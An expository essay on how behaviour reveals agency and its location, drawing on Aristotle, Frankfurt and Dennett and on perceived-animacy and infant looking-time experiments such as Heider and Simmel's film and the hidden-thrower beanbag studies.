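# Behaviour as Evidence of Agency, and Objects That Act Through a Controller

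## What does it mean for an object to act through a controller?

An object acts through a controller when something other than the object chooses and corrects its movements. A car with a driver is an everyday example. An observer might see the car change lanes to get round a parked van, turn back from a closed street, find another way and stop at the airport. The car behaves as if it were trying to get there, and an observer who expects it to keep heading for the airport will mostly be right. But the goal belongs to the driver, and a different driver could take the same car somewhere else.

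Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of agency, the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense, in which things act on one another whenever they affect one another causally, so that agents are "virtually everywhere", and a much narrower and more usual sense that reserves agency for intentional action. Neither sense helps much on the bridge, because the broad one makes the pothole an agent too, and the narrow one requires the observer to settle what is in somebody's mind before saying anything about the traffic. A sense in between works better, in which an *agent* is a system whose behaviour is guided towards goals. Philosophers disagree about what that guidance has to consist of.

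The car's behaviour raises three questions that are easily confused: whether any agent is at work, where it is, and which agent it is. The detour round the closed street is decent evidence that some agent is at work, since a car rolling because its handbrake had slipped would have hit the barrier. The detour is hardly any evidence of where the agent is. The agent is usually in the driver's seat, but somebody could be steering by radio from an office, or a computer under the bonnet could be driving. An observer who knows that a person is at the wheel may still not know whether it is the owner or the owner's brother, which the police would need to find out if the car hit a cyclist.

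A *controller* is whatever selects and corrects the movements of an object, which is called the *controlled object*. When someone drives a car, the driver is the controller and the car is the controlled object. The driver has *direct agency* because she guides her own behaviour. The car has *indirect agency*, meaning that its behaviour is goal-directed because a separate controller guides it. A *device* is a system best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, with no mention of goals. The brake is a device, since pressing the pedal closes the pads. The whole car is also a device if its inputs include the turning of the steering wheel and the pressing of the pedals. The same car can therefore look like an agent to someone who sees only its route and like a device to someone who also sees the pedals, because they have drawn the *system boundary*, the line between the system being judged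 and its surroundings, in different places. If tinted windows hide the driver, she is a *hidden operator*, a controller that the observer cannot see.

### Aristotle's stick

Aristotle first stated the problem in *Physics*, Book VIII, with a stick in place of the car. A stick moves a stone, a hand moves the stick, and a man moves the hand. The chain stops with the man because he does not need something else to move him. Aristotle grants that the stick moves the stone, but says the man moves it "more strictly", because the stick does not move the man and could do nothing without him, whereas he could move the stone without the stick. He thinks some mover must come first, since an infinite series of movers, each needing another behind it, would have no first term.

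Aristotle also asked which stretch of such a chain moves itself, and he answered by taking pieces away. Let A move B, and let B move a third thing, G, while nothing moves A. The whole of A, B and G moves itself. Take away G, and A and B together still do. Take away A, and B and G do not, because B only ever passed on the motion it got from A. So strictly, he concludes, only A and B together move themselves. Put a driver for A, a car for B and a trailer for G, and the result is familiar: unhitch the trailer and the car drives on, remove the driver and both vehicles stay where they are. Removing a part in this way is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what else changes, and it reveals a dependence that somebody watching the intact convoy could only guess at. (Whether driver and car then make up one agent is a dispute of its own.)

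Aristotle's model of the *self-propelled* thing, one able to start moving without a push or pull from outside, was the animal. Animals raise a different doubt from the stone. He thought it was clear that something moves an animal, but hard to say what in the animal does the moving and what is moved, and he compared the case to a ship. He did not count rising flames and falling stones as self-movers. One of his reasons, which is close to a behavioural test, was that a thing that can make itself walk can also make itself stop, whereas fire only goes up.

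However, the chain traces motion back to a source and leaves out continuing control, which matters for the car. Most of the force that moves a car comes from burning petrol, but the driver controls it all the way to the airport. In another of Aristotle's examples, a ball bounces off a wall, and he says the real cause of its motion is the thrower, not the wall. That seems fair, but the thrower can't control the ball after letting go. The term "first mover" covers both the thrower and the driver, so it doesn't distinguish starting a motion from controlling it throughout.

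### Frankfurt's spider and the coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of action on that continuing say. He asks what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. The usual answer was a causal theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard one. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like that of a driver who wants to take the airport exit and is so frightened by the thought of missing it that his arm jerks and the car veers into the exit. His desire caused the movement, and the movement got him what he wanted, but he did not steer into the exit.

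Frankfurt argued that there would always be such cases, because whatever causes a theory lists could also produce a mere bodily movement. He concluded that an action differs from a mere bodily movement in the agent's relation to the movement while it is happening, not in what came before it.

Frankfurt's spider example draws the distinction without appealing to intentions. In one case, a spider walks along the ground. In another, a boy pulls strings tied to its legs so that they move in the same pattern, with the same effect. The spider makes the movements itself in the first case, but they only happen to it in the second. Someone watching a film that showed the legs but not the strings could not tell the two cases apart. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists in human life, so what distinguishes action cannot be a higher faculty that spiders lack. But Donald Davidson, who laid the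 groundwork for the causal theory, thought that only creatures with language have the attitudes the theory requires. On that view, the walking spider performs no intentional action either. A defender of the theory can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that it describes one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds.

The spider on strings also shows why it helps to ask separately whether a system can act at all and whether a particular behaviour exercises its agency. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) calls these the problem of agenthood and the problem of action. The spider can act, but its movements on the strings are not its actions. An ordinary car cannot act, so the problem of action doesn't arise for it. Its route is still goal-directed, so we also have to ask whose agency the route expresses.

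Frankfurt's own account, as Carter lays it out, requires an action to be purposive and to be guided by the agent. Behaviour is purposive when it is subject to adjustments that compensate for whatever would otherwise throw it off course. The widening of pupils as the light fades is purposive in this sense, but it isn't an action, because the person doesn't guide it. The least clear part of the view is probably what makes an adjusting mechanism count as the agent's own guidance, when the pupil's mechanism does not.

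The example of the coasting driver separates guidance from prior causes most clearly. A car rolls downhill under gravity alone, and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the driver still guides the movement because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so more or less effectively. The driver is in control because of what would have happened if the car had begun to drift, even though the slope produces its motion.

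Being prepared to correct a car's course and being able to do so are separate conditions. A driver who has fallen asleep is not prepared to correct it, while a driver on sheet ice is prepared but unable. On a straight, empty hill, though, both cars may follow the same path as one that is properly driven. This kind of guidance does not show in the car's behaviour until something calls for a correction, such as a dog in the road.

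Many causal theorists, including Michael Bratman and Alfred Mele, now think that intentions help guide an action as well as start it. They can reply that a standing intention to keep the car on the road could be the cause that seemed to be missing on the hill. Both sides now look at what happens during the movement, so the remaining dispute is whether guidance must have a mental state as its cause.

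A more awkward objection comes from Frankfurt's own earlier argument, made in 1969, that a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise. In the kind of case he used, a second person stands by, ready to force the act if the first one wavers, but never has to. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance view. For example, a learner in a driving-school car might take the airport road unprompted, when the instructor, who has a second set of controls, would have forced the car onto that road anyway. If control means being able to make one's corrections take effect, only the instructor controlled the choice of road, even though the instructor did nothing and most people would say that the learner drove.

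Later philosophers have extended the guidance view to habitual and automatic actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds these versions inadequate and recommends a different claim of Frankfurt's, that actions and mere movements are different in themselves. Whichever theory of guidance is right, the coasting car shows that one cannot always find the controller by asking what pushed first.

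### Dennett's stances

Frankfurt asked what is in fact steering, while Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how an observer can predict what a thing will do next. He distinguished several strategies, which he called stances. In the *physical stance*, one works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe given its situation, what it ought to want, and what it would then be reasonable for it to do.

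The physical stance is enough to predict when a falling stone will land, given the height of the drop and the pull of gravity. We could also say that the stone wants to be on the ground and believes that down is the way there, and the prediction would be right, but we would learn nothing from it. Dennett (1981) makes this point in *True Believers* about the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

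A thermostat is a borderline case. If we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, we correctly predict that it will switch on the boiler. An engineer can make the same prediction from the mechanism. Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he argues that they have little content. The same mechanism would regulate volume if connected to a water tank, or speed if connected to a train, so nothing in it concerns heat in particular. He thinks a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, though the difference is very large.

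Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition, under which a want must unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but "it wanted food" does. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism explains every episode. This seems a better test than predictive success alone. The car on its way to the airport passes it, since the lane change, the U-turn and the detour have no common mechanical trigger, and the destination explains all three.

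The intentional stance is useful for predicting what a chess computer will do. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the computer has about the position. This seldom identifies a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. The same person can change stance with the task, treating the machine as a rational player when playing against it, studying the program when redesigning it, and checking the wiring when repairing it.

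An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter, as Dennett insisted in 1981. One can even calculate how much better one description fits the behaviour than another. Many philosophers require more than success before they ascribe beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the causal theory hold that it is right to ascribe them only to something with the appropriate internal states. They would readily exclude the car, but they would have to look inside it first.

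Under the intentional stance, a goal-based description is judged by how well it predicts, which doesn't establish where the goal resides. One of Dennett's examples involves a car. A human and a Martian compete at prediction. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone: somebody is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian, who uses only physics, has to calculate every junction and near-collision along the route to reach the same prediction. Suppose instead that the human had heard no call but had watched this car make the same trip every Friday. "The car wants to be home by seven, with a stop at the wine shop" would predict its movements about as well, but it would attribute the driver's goal to the car.

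This is a problem for Dennett's boldest claim, that a true believer is nothing more than a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. Taken literally, the claim makes a car a true believer if the bodywork is the system's boundary. Dennett does say that once the strategy has worked on an object, we should look for internal states that could serve as its representations of the world. In the family car, that search leads to the driver. He also mentions remote-controlled space probes, which even clever engineers find hard to think about without treating them as trying and wanting. For a probe, the search may have to go outside the object, to a control room on Earth.

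## What in a thing's movement suggests that an agent is at work?

Watching something move for a few seconds is often enough to give people the impression that it is acting, even when it looks nothing like a person or an animal. They don't have to look for internal states or a control room first. Psychologists call this impression *perceived animacy*, and for about eighty years they have been trying to find out which features of a movement produce it.

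### Heider and Simmel's film

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by laying cardboard cut-outs on a glass plate and moving them a short distance between exposures.

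A first group of 34 women wrote down what happened in the film. Thirty-three described the figures as animate beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, she hides in a room, and she and the second man escape from the first, who smashes up the room in a rage. The remaining viewer wrote about triangles entering and leaving a rectangle, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

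Two further groups were told to treat the figures as people, so their answers are weaker evidence on whether the impression arises unprompted. They do show how much the impression depends on the film. Of the 36 viewers who watched it forwards, 35 described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". All but two of the 44 who watched it backwards still described human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, it was a father quarrelling with his wife about their child.

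Running the film backwards also helped Heider and Simmel work out how viewers decide which of two moving things is responsible for a movement. When the large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and the small one moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. In the reversed film the small one moves first, so it seems to hit the large one. Viewers can't use the order of events to decide whether the triangle moves the door, because the two move together. Yet every viewer saw the triangle moving the door, whichever way the film ran. Heider and Simmel explained this by pointing out that the door never moved in any scene without a figure touching it, whereas the figures often moved alone. They thought viewers would have seen the door push the triangle if the film had shown the door moving alone and the triangle never doing so. This resembles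 Aristotle's method of taking pieces away from a chain, except that the film already showed the pieces apart in other scenes.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two things move in file without touching. Heider and Simmel use the example of two animals running through high grass. If a dog is behind a rabbit, we see a chase, but if a small rabbit is behind a big one, we see the small one following. In the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc moved behind the large triangle. Four viewers described this as a chase, and five said the large triangle was leading the others. The viewers all saw the same paths, but chose the reading that suited the characters they had already given the figures.

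The figures in the film start, stop, turn, collide and respond to one another, often within a few seconds, so it is impossible to tell which features of the movement matter. Later experimenters removed most of these features.

### Starting, turning and changing speed

Aristotle's account of self-movers would suggest that the cue is starting to move without a push. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* (Träuble, Pauen and Poulin-Dubois, 2014) describes an experiment that tested this cue on adults with a single moving dot. The experimenters varied how self-propelled the dot looked, and the more self-propelled it looked, the more animate viewers judged it to be. The display gave no information about form beyond the dot itself, and the dot had nothing to interact with.

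Pauen and Träuble had earlier studied what infants do when they can't tell which of two objects is self-propelled. Seven-month-olds watched an unfamiliar animal and a ball, joined together, move about a small stage. When the infants later saw the two lying still and apart, they expected the animal, not the ball, to start moving again. This expectation disappeared when the experimenters removed the animal's face or replaced its furry body with a plastic spiral. Because the movement didn't show which object was self-propelled, the infants relied on what the objects looked like.

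Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) ran the best-known study of speed and direction with adults, showing them one object at a time crossing an empty background. As Träuble and colleagues summarise the results, changes of speed and direction were crucial to whether the object looked animate, especially if it also turned to point the way it was going. The empty background probably matters, because an object that turns without hitting anything, unlike a billiard ball bouncing off a cushion, seems to cause the turn itself.

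Westfall's *Perceiving Agency*, a philosophical defence of the view that people literally see agents, describes an experiment by Pratt and colleagues (2010). Four objects moved around a screen, bouncing off each other and the walls in predictable ways, until one changed direction without hitting anything. People then had to notice an object vanishing, or recognise a shape that appeared inside one. They were faster when this happened to the object that had turned by itself, which suggests that the turn had already drawn their attention.

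Träuble and colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants use the same cues. They showed 35 infants pictures of a dog and a truck, or of a cow and a motorcycle, and lowered a screen that turned both pictures into identical grey shadows. One shadow then crossed the display. It either went straight at a constant speed, or changed speed four times and made three turns of about 45 degrees. Finally, another screen slid away to reveal one of the two objects. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked for an average of 4.54 seconds when the object did not fit the movement, such as a truck after the turning path, and 3.19 seconds when it did. Thirty of the 35 looked longer when the object did not fit.

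An infant who expects a truck to go straight at a steady speed will be wrong about most trucks in traffic. A driven truck speeds up, slows down and turns with its front pointing the way it is going, which is how the experimenters made the dog move. The cue therefore can't distinguish a driven truck from a running animal.

### Reaching the same place another way

A thing can start moving and swerve without heading anywhere in particular. In an essay in *AI & Agency* (2019), a collection by Newman, Birhane and colleagues, the philosopher Jon Bowen sees the mark of goal-directed behaviour in how a thing responds to obstacles, flexibly changing its method to pursue the same result. A dropped object stops when it reaches the ground, but a person who wants to go further down can fetch a shovel, and then a drill if the shovel is not enough.

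Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, summarise earlier research which found that 12-month-olds treat even a geometric figure as an agent if it repeatedly reaches the same end point by various paths. In a simple experiment by Woodward (1998), infants watched a human hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy than when it went to the new place and took the same toy, as if they had expected it to keep reaching for the same toy. However, Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that the infants may simply have associated the hand with the toy, without thinking that the hand moved in order to get it.

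More generally, things that aren't agents can reach one place by many paths. A marble released at different points in a bowl takes a different path to the bottom each time. But it never climbs the side to reach a lower place beyond the rim. The driver who turns back from the closed street does the equivalent when she drives away from the airport for a while in order to get there.

Experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues in the 1990s came closer to isolating this. Infants of 9 and 12 months repeatedly watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle and came to rest against another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two endings. In one, the ball jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the second ball. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, even though the straight path was new to them.

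To check whether infants just find a jump over empty space more interesting to watch, the experimenters ran the same tests with other infants who had first seen the obstacle standing behind the moving ball, so that the jump had never been necessary. These infants did not develop the same expectation, although both groups had watched the same movement to the same end point and only the position of the obstacle differed. Csibra concludes that infants relate a movement to both its surroundings and its end point, and see a goal only if the movement is an efficient way of getting there. He calls this way of interpreting events the *teleological stance*, which is like Dennett's intentional stance but ascribes no beliefs or desires.

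Infants can also infer a goal they never see reached. In another animation, a large ball followed a small one. The small ball slipped through a gap between two barriers, and the large one went round them and carried on in the same direction until both had left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it followed the small one through. A second group saw what happened beyond the edge of the screen, where the small ball had stopped. They looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if the large ball stopped beside it. The infants evidently saw the large ball as trying to catch the small one.

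These experiments also suggest that self-propulsion is not a necessary cue. Csibra reports that infants attribute goals more readily to self-propelled things, but don't need direct evidence of what started the movement. This matters for cars, which are often already moving when we first see them. However, judging efficiency requires a fairly complete view of the surroundings. The driver's U-turn looks inefficient to an observer who cannot see that the street is closed.

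### Taking turns

Another possible cue is that the thing reacts to someone, which none of the cues so far requires. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether a reaction is enough for infants to treat something as an agent. They showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar object and watched whether the infants would look where it turned, as they do with people. The infants followed its turns if it had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and flashed a light in response to their sounds and hand waves. If the object had no face and did not respond to them, they didn't follow its turns.

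Beier and Carey asked whether infants draw the same conclusion when the object responds to someone else. Their object was brown, furry and about the size of a shoebox, with a small cushion at one end that might have been a head. In one condition, an experimenter smiled and talked to it for a minute, and it beeped after each line. In another, he clapped his hands towards it, as adults do in games with babies. In a third, he looked at the floor in silence while the object beeped by itself. In each condition, the object then turned four times to one side or the other, and the experimenters measured how much longer infants looked in the direction it had turned than in the opposite direction.

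Over the four turns, the difference averaged 2.56 seconds after the conversation and 2.05 after the clapping. After the silent condition it was -0.20, which is no better than chance. The clapping result is less secure, because it was not significant on two other measures of where infants looked. The silent condition also shows that self-propulsion was not enough here, because the object had beeped, flashed and turned with no visible push.

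In a second experiment, the experimenter knocked two sticks together with a blank face while looking at his hands. The timing of the object's replies was the same as before, but the infants no longer followed it, and the average difference was 0.07 seconds. A third experiment tested whether this was because he had shown no interest in the object. He stared at it while knocking the sticks, and the infants still didn't follow it. For infants to follow the object, it therefore had to take turns with a person in an exchange that also looked social, with some warmth or the form of a familiar game. When Beier and Carey asked adults to describe a green version of the object, the adults' answers depended on context in a similar way.

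A reliable response is probably not enough to suggest agency, since a piano responds to every key a pianist presses and a mirror image responds to every movement of the person in front of it. Watson suggested in the 1970s that infants prefer a response that is frequent but imperfect, which would exclude the mirror. The infants in Beier and Carey's study seem to have applied a stricter standard when they were only watching.

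A puppeteer behind the stage wall turned the object with a short stick and worked the light and the buzzer. The infants who followed the object's turns were right that someone was responding to the experimenter, but they could not see that it was the puppeteer.

### Chasing and facing

Pursuit usually combines several of these cues. A pursuer changes direction when its target does, cuts corners, and faces the way it is going. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) separated facing from following in an experiment that Westfall describes at length. People moved a cursor around a screen full of V-shaped chevrons that wandered at random. When the chevrons kept turning to point at the cursor, people had a strong impression that the chevrons were chasing them. The impression vanished when the chevrons pointed 90 degrees away from the cursor, though they moved about just as randomly. The experimenters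 called this the "wolfpack effect".

In a further version, people had to escape a red "wolf" that really was chasing them while also avoiding the chevrons. They did best when the chevrons pointed at right angles to the cursor, worse when the chevrons pointed at the wolf, and worst when they pointed at the cursor. The chevrons' direction was no help in the task, so people would have done better to ignore it, but apparently they could not.

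### Whether people see agents or infer them

Viewers of these displays say they see a chase, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether to take them literally. One view is that people see only shapes, colours and motion, and infer the chase from these. The opposing view is that vision itself presents a shape as an agent, much as it presents the shape as red. Heider and Simmel did not settle the matter, because they used "perception" for every mental process that follows stimulation of the senses, which would include inference.

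Westfall argues that the detection of animacy behaves like perception, partly because it is very fast. Kirchner and Thorpe (2006) found that people shown two photographs at once could reliably move their eyes towards the one containing an animal in about 120 milliseconds. Nobody doubts that people see colours, yet in a separate study people took between 160 and 200 milliseconds on average to look at the odd-coloured diamond in a group, even when they knew which colour to expect. However, the two studies used different displays, and the first is evidence about what animals look like, not how they move.

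The wolfpack effect is better evidence about movement. Westfall says that he still sees the chevrons as chasing him when he tries to see them as inanimate. Someone who had only reasoned their way to that conclusion would normally give it up on learning that the chevrons move at random, but the impression persists, as a visual illusion does.

A defender of the austere view can accept all this and still say that vision picks out a low-level pattern, such as a turn without a collision or a point aimed at the viewer. Westfall recognises that the experiments don't rule this out, so he also considers what the various cues have in common. He argues that it can't be unpredictability, because a plastic bag blowing in the wind is unpredictable but usually looks inanimate, while a dog that races to the door whenever the bell rings is predictable but looks animate. Nor can it be life, since most plants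 don't look animate and some robots do. He proposes that to perceive animate motion is to perceive behaviour, and to perceive an animate object is to perceive an agent. Vision would then direct our attention to the things we can best understand by asking what they want and believe. This explains why a sleeping dog still looks animate. It is a plausible account of what the capacity is for, but detecting low-level patterns that usually accompany agents would direct our attention to nearly the same things, so it is hard to see which experiment would decide between the two views.

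Bowen also thinks that people perceive goal-directed behaviour directly, but he defines it by the overall pattern of what a system does rather than by the inner causes of its movements. On that definition, an observer can correctly see the car's route as goal-directed without seeing the car as an agent.

The two sides may each be right about part of the process. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, model it as two interacting processes. One uses simple features to search the whole scene at once for goal-directed movement, while the other works from the top down, selecting what to consider and inferring its intentions. This fits Heider and Simmel's finding that viewers agreed about many of the actions but could not infer a motive from the movement alone. Fourteen people in their first group explained the same movement, in which the disc went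 into the house during the fight. Eleven said that the disc was hiding or running for shelter, and one said that it didn't want to be with the large triangle. The other two did not attribute the movement to the disc, saying that the large triangle had pushed it in.

### Mistaking boulders for bears

The impression of agency, whether seen or inferred, can be wrong in more than one way. Viewers were right that something was guiding the large triangle, because Heider and Simmel had chosen its every position, but they were wrong about where the guidance came from. With the chevrons, people were wrong about the pursuit as well. A program kept turning the chevrons to face the cursor, but nothing was steering them towards it. An animator or a program set every shape's path in these displays, so the cues, like the car's detour, show that a movement looks guided but not what guides it.

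Some theorists attribute such mistakes to a general bias towards detecting agents. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) sets out and criticises the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's version, which starts with a jogger in bear country. The jogger will probably mistake a boulder for a bear at first glance, and Guthrie considers this a reasonable strategy of "better safe than sorry". Suppose, using invented figures, that running from a boulder wastes 1 unit of effort and that failing to run from a bear is 10,000 times as bad. If *p* is the chance that the shape is a bear, staying put has an expected loss of 10,000 × *p*, and running has an expected loss of 1 × (1 - *p*), ignoring the effort of running from a real bear. Running is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than about 1 in 10,000, so a jogger who follows this policy will run from many boulders.

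The calculation justifies running, but not believing that the boulder is a bear. The jogger could run while thinking it's almost certainly a boulder. So even if Guthrie is right about how harmful each mistake would be, it doesn't follow that people hold many false beliefs about agents.

Airenti objects that the jogger's illusion is a brief mistake that a second look corrects. She also denies that seeing a face in the moon means treating the moon as an agent, since people also see coaches and waterfalls in clouds, which suggests a general tendency to find familiar shapes. On her view, people treat things as having minds because of how they interact with them. They reproach a car that won't start or curse a door that won't open, though they know it has no mind, and the rest of the time they treat the same car as an ordinary object. She also cites studies in which pet owners attributed advanced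 abilities and emotions to their own animals but not to other people's. This is a good argument against explaining all anthropomorphism as misperception. But it concerns how people attribute thoughts and feelings more than how they first detect an agent, so Guthrie could accept it and keep his claim about the first glance.

The experiments on movement give the over-detection hypothesis some support. People's attention goes to anything that turns by itself, and the chevrons distracted them even when the distraction hurt their performance. Heider and Simmel found that 33 of 34 viewers described the moving shapes as agents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Showing a bias would require comparing how often people see agents where there are none with how often they miss real ones, and the first group saw no film of unguided movement.

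Other results fit poorly with a bias that applies to everything. Nobody who watched the film took the door for an agent, although it moved. Beier and Carey's silent condition fits even less well. The infants saw a furry object with something like a head turn from side to side with no visible push, and they did not follow it. A puppeteer was moving the object, so if the infants made a mistake, it was missing an agent. Guthrie could reply that a beeping box is not a threat, but then the bias he describes would apply only where missing an agent is dangerous.

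## How do people decide that someone else is moving an object?

When a tennis ball flies over a garden fence, people assume that somebody threw it, but they don't assume this about a cat that comes over the fence. They see only the end of the movement in both cases, so they must be relying on what they already believe about balls and cats. Psychologists have studied how early this reasoning starts by throwing things onto a stage in front of infants while keeping the thrower out of sight.

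### A beanbag over a wall

In *Secret Agents*, Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) staged the tennis-ball case for forty 12-month-olds. Each infant first played with a red beanbag, to make it clear that the beanbag did not move by itself. A hidden experimenter then threw it over a low wall onto the stage, always from the same side. The throws continued until the infant looked for less than half as long as at first, or until the tenth throw. In the test, the beanbag flew in as before, and then a bare human arm reached onto the stage from either the same side or the opposite side.

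The twenty infants who saw the arm looked for an average of 8.1 seconds when it came from the opposite side and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. Sixteen of them looked longer when it came from the opposite side. The other twenty infants saw a toy train roll in instead, and the side it came from made no difference (7.7 seconds for the opposite side and 7.6 for the same side). If the infants had only learned that things arrive from one side, a train from the other side should have seemed as odd as an arm from there. The infants seem to have worked out that someone was beyond the wall, and on which side.

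Saxe and her colleagues repeated the experiment with sixteen more 12-month-olds and a small furry puppet with two legs and googly eyes. Before the test, the infants watched the puppet jump slowly across the bare stage for 20 seconds, apparently by itself. When it later came over the wall, the infants looked for 12.1 seconds if the hand appeared on the opposite side and 14.5 seconds if it appeared on the same side, which is not a reliable difference. They evidently did not expect to find someone throwing a puppet that could jump. They also looked at the hand for much longer overall than the infants who had seen the beanbag, as if they had not expected a hand at all.

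But the puppet was a marionette, and an experimenter above the stage moved it by black threads that were invisible against the black background. The infants correctly inferred a thrower for the beanbag but missed the puppeteer, much like someone watching a film of Frankfurt's spider with the strings out of sight. They seem to look for a mover only when the object can't move itself, which is a sensible rule but fails when someone hides the strings.

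The groups were small, and the contrast between the beanbag and the puppet is the weakest part of the evidence. Saxe and colleagues compared the two with a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives a *p* value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The puppet also differed from the beanbag in several ways, so the infants may have relied on its fur and eyes as much as on its jumping.

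The basic finding held up better. Forty 10-month-olds looked for 10.5 seconds when the hand came from the opposite side and 8.4 seconds when it came from the same side. The results were no different for the half who had only seen the beanbag lying still and had never handled it, so the infants were not just associating the beanbag with the hands that had passed it to them.

All of this assumes that infants look longer at what they don't expect. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that researchers still disagree about what causes longer looking. The cause could be a violated expectation, a feature of the display that attracts attention, or a wish to explain something surprising. The train makes a simple preference for one side of the stage unlikely, but it doesn't show what an infant is thinking when it stares at the hand.

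### Hands, trains and puppets

Saxe and her colleagues suggested several possible reasons why infants might expect a hand but not a train. A hand is the right shape for gripping a beanbag, infants see hands moving things all the time, and by 10 months they already expect hands to pursue goals.

Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing Who Dunnit*, report experiments that begin to separate these explanations. Twenty infants aged nine and a half months watched beanbags fly out from behind two screens. The screens then dropped for eight seconds to reveal a motionless hand behind one and a toy train behind the other. When a beanbag flew out after the screens went back up, the infants looked for 8.3 seconds if it came from the train's side and 5.7 seconds if it came from the hand's side, although they had never seen the hand touch a beanbag. The effect came almost entirely from the 12 infants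 whose interest in the throws had dropped off before the test. Eleven of those 12 looked longer when the beanbag came from the train's side, but only three of the other eight did.

Another twenty infants saw a furry puppet in place of the hand. The puppet had no arms and was about the size of the beanbag, so it could hardly have thrown it. The infants still looked longer when the beanbag came from the train's side (7.2 seconds against 5.1). This counts against the idea that they were judging whether the thing could grip, or using a rule that applied only to hands. It doesn't show whether they were responding to the puppet's looks or its movement.

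This puppet was also a marionette that an experimenter worked from above. When the infants accepted it as the source of the beanbag's motion, they treated a controlled object as a controller. In Aristotle's chain, this is like tracing the stone's motion back to the stick but not to the person who moves the stick.

In a third experiment, the beanbag flew out of one of two boxes, and the fronts of both boxes then opened to reveal a hand in one and a colourful block in the other. Twelve of sixteen 10-month-olds and twelve of sixteen 7-month-olds looked longer when the hand was in the box the beanbag had not come from. Saxe and colleagues are cautious about the younger group's result because those infants had not lost interest in the throws beforehand, and only those who saw the hand there on their first test trial showed the effect.

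At the same age, infants pay attention to what a hand is doing to an object that moves with it. In Leslie (1984), 7-month-olds repeatedly watched a film of a hand and a doll moving away together. They regained interest when the hand went from touching the doll to not touching it, or vice versa, but did not react to the same change when another inanimate object replaced the hand. In Träuble and Pauen (2011), infants saw a furry object with eyes moving with a hand, and they attributed the motion to the hand. When the furry object moved with a ball instead, they attributed the motion to the furry object, as in Pauen and Träuble's earlier experiment. Infants can therefore see the same object as the mover or the thing moved, depending on what it moves with.

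Muentener and Carey (2010) found that infants do take a toy train to be the source of a box's motion. When the box changed physically instead of moving, infants attributed the change to a hand or to an unfamiliar self-moving thing with eyes, but not to the train. These results are compatible with the beanbag experiments if infants accept that one object can pass its motion on to another but still expect an agent at the start of the chain. Saxe and her colleagues suggest that infants hold a general principle of this kind, which is close to Aristotle's argument for a first mover.

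The beanbag experiments also bear on a dispute with Csibra and his colleagues about what infants attribute goals to. On Csibra's teleological account, the goal belongs to the action, so an infant needn't work out whose goal it is. Saxe and her colleagues modelled the beanbag's flight on one of his group's animations, in which an object flies over a wall. They argue that infants sort things into agents and inanimate objects, because the infants looked for an agent only when the flying object was inanimate. They think the infants probably attributed the goal of getting the beanbag over the wall to the unseen thrower. But they measured only where the infants expected a hand to be, and they acknowledge that they would need further experiments to show that the infants attributed a goal to anyone. Csibra could accept that infants look for the cause of an inert object's motion and still hold that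 they identify goals in another way.

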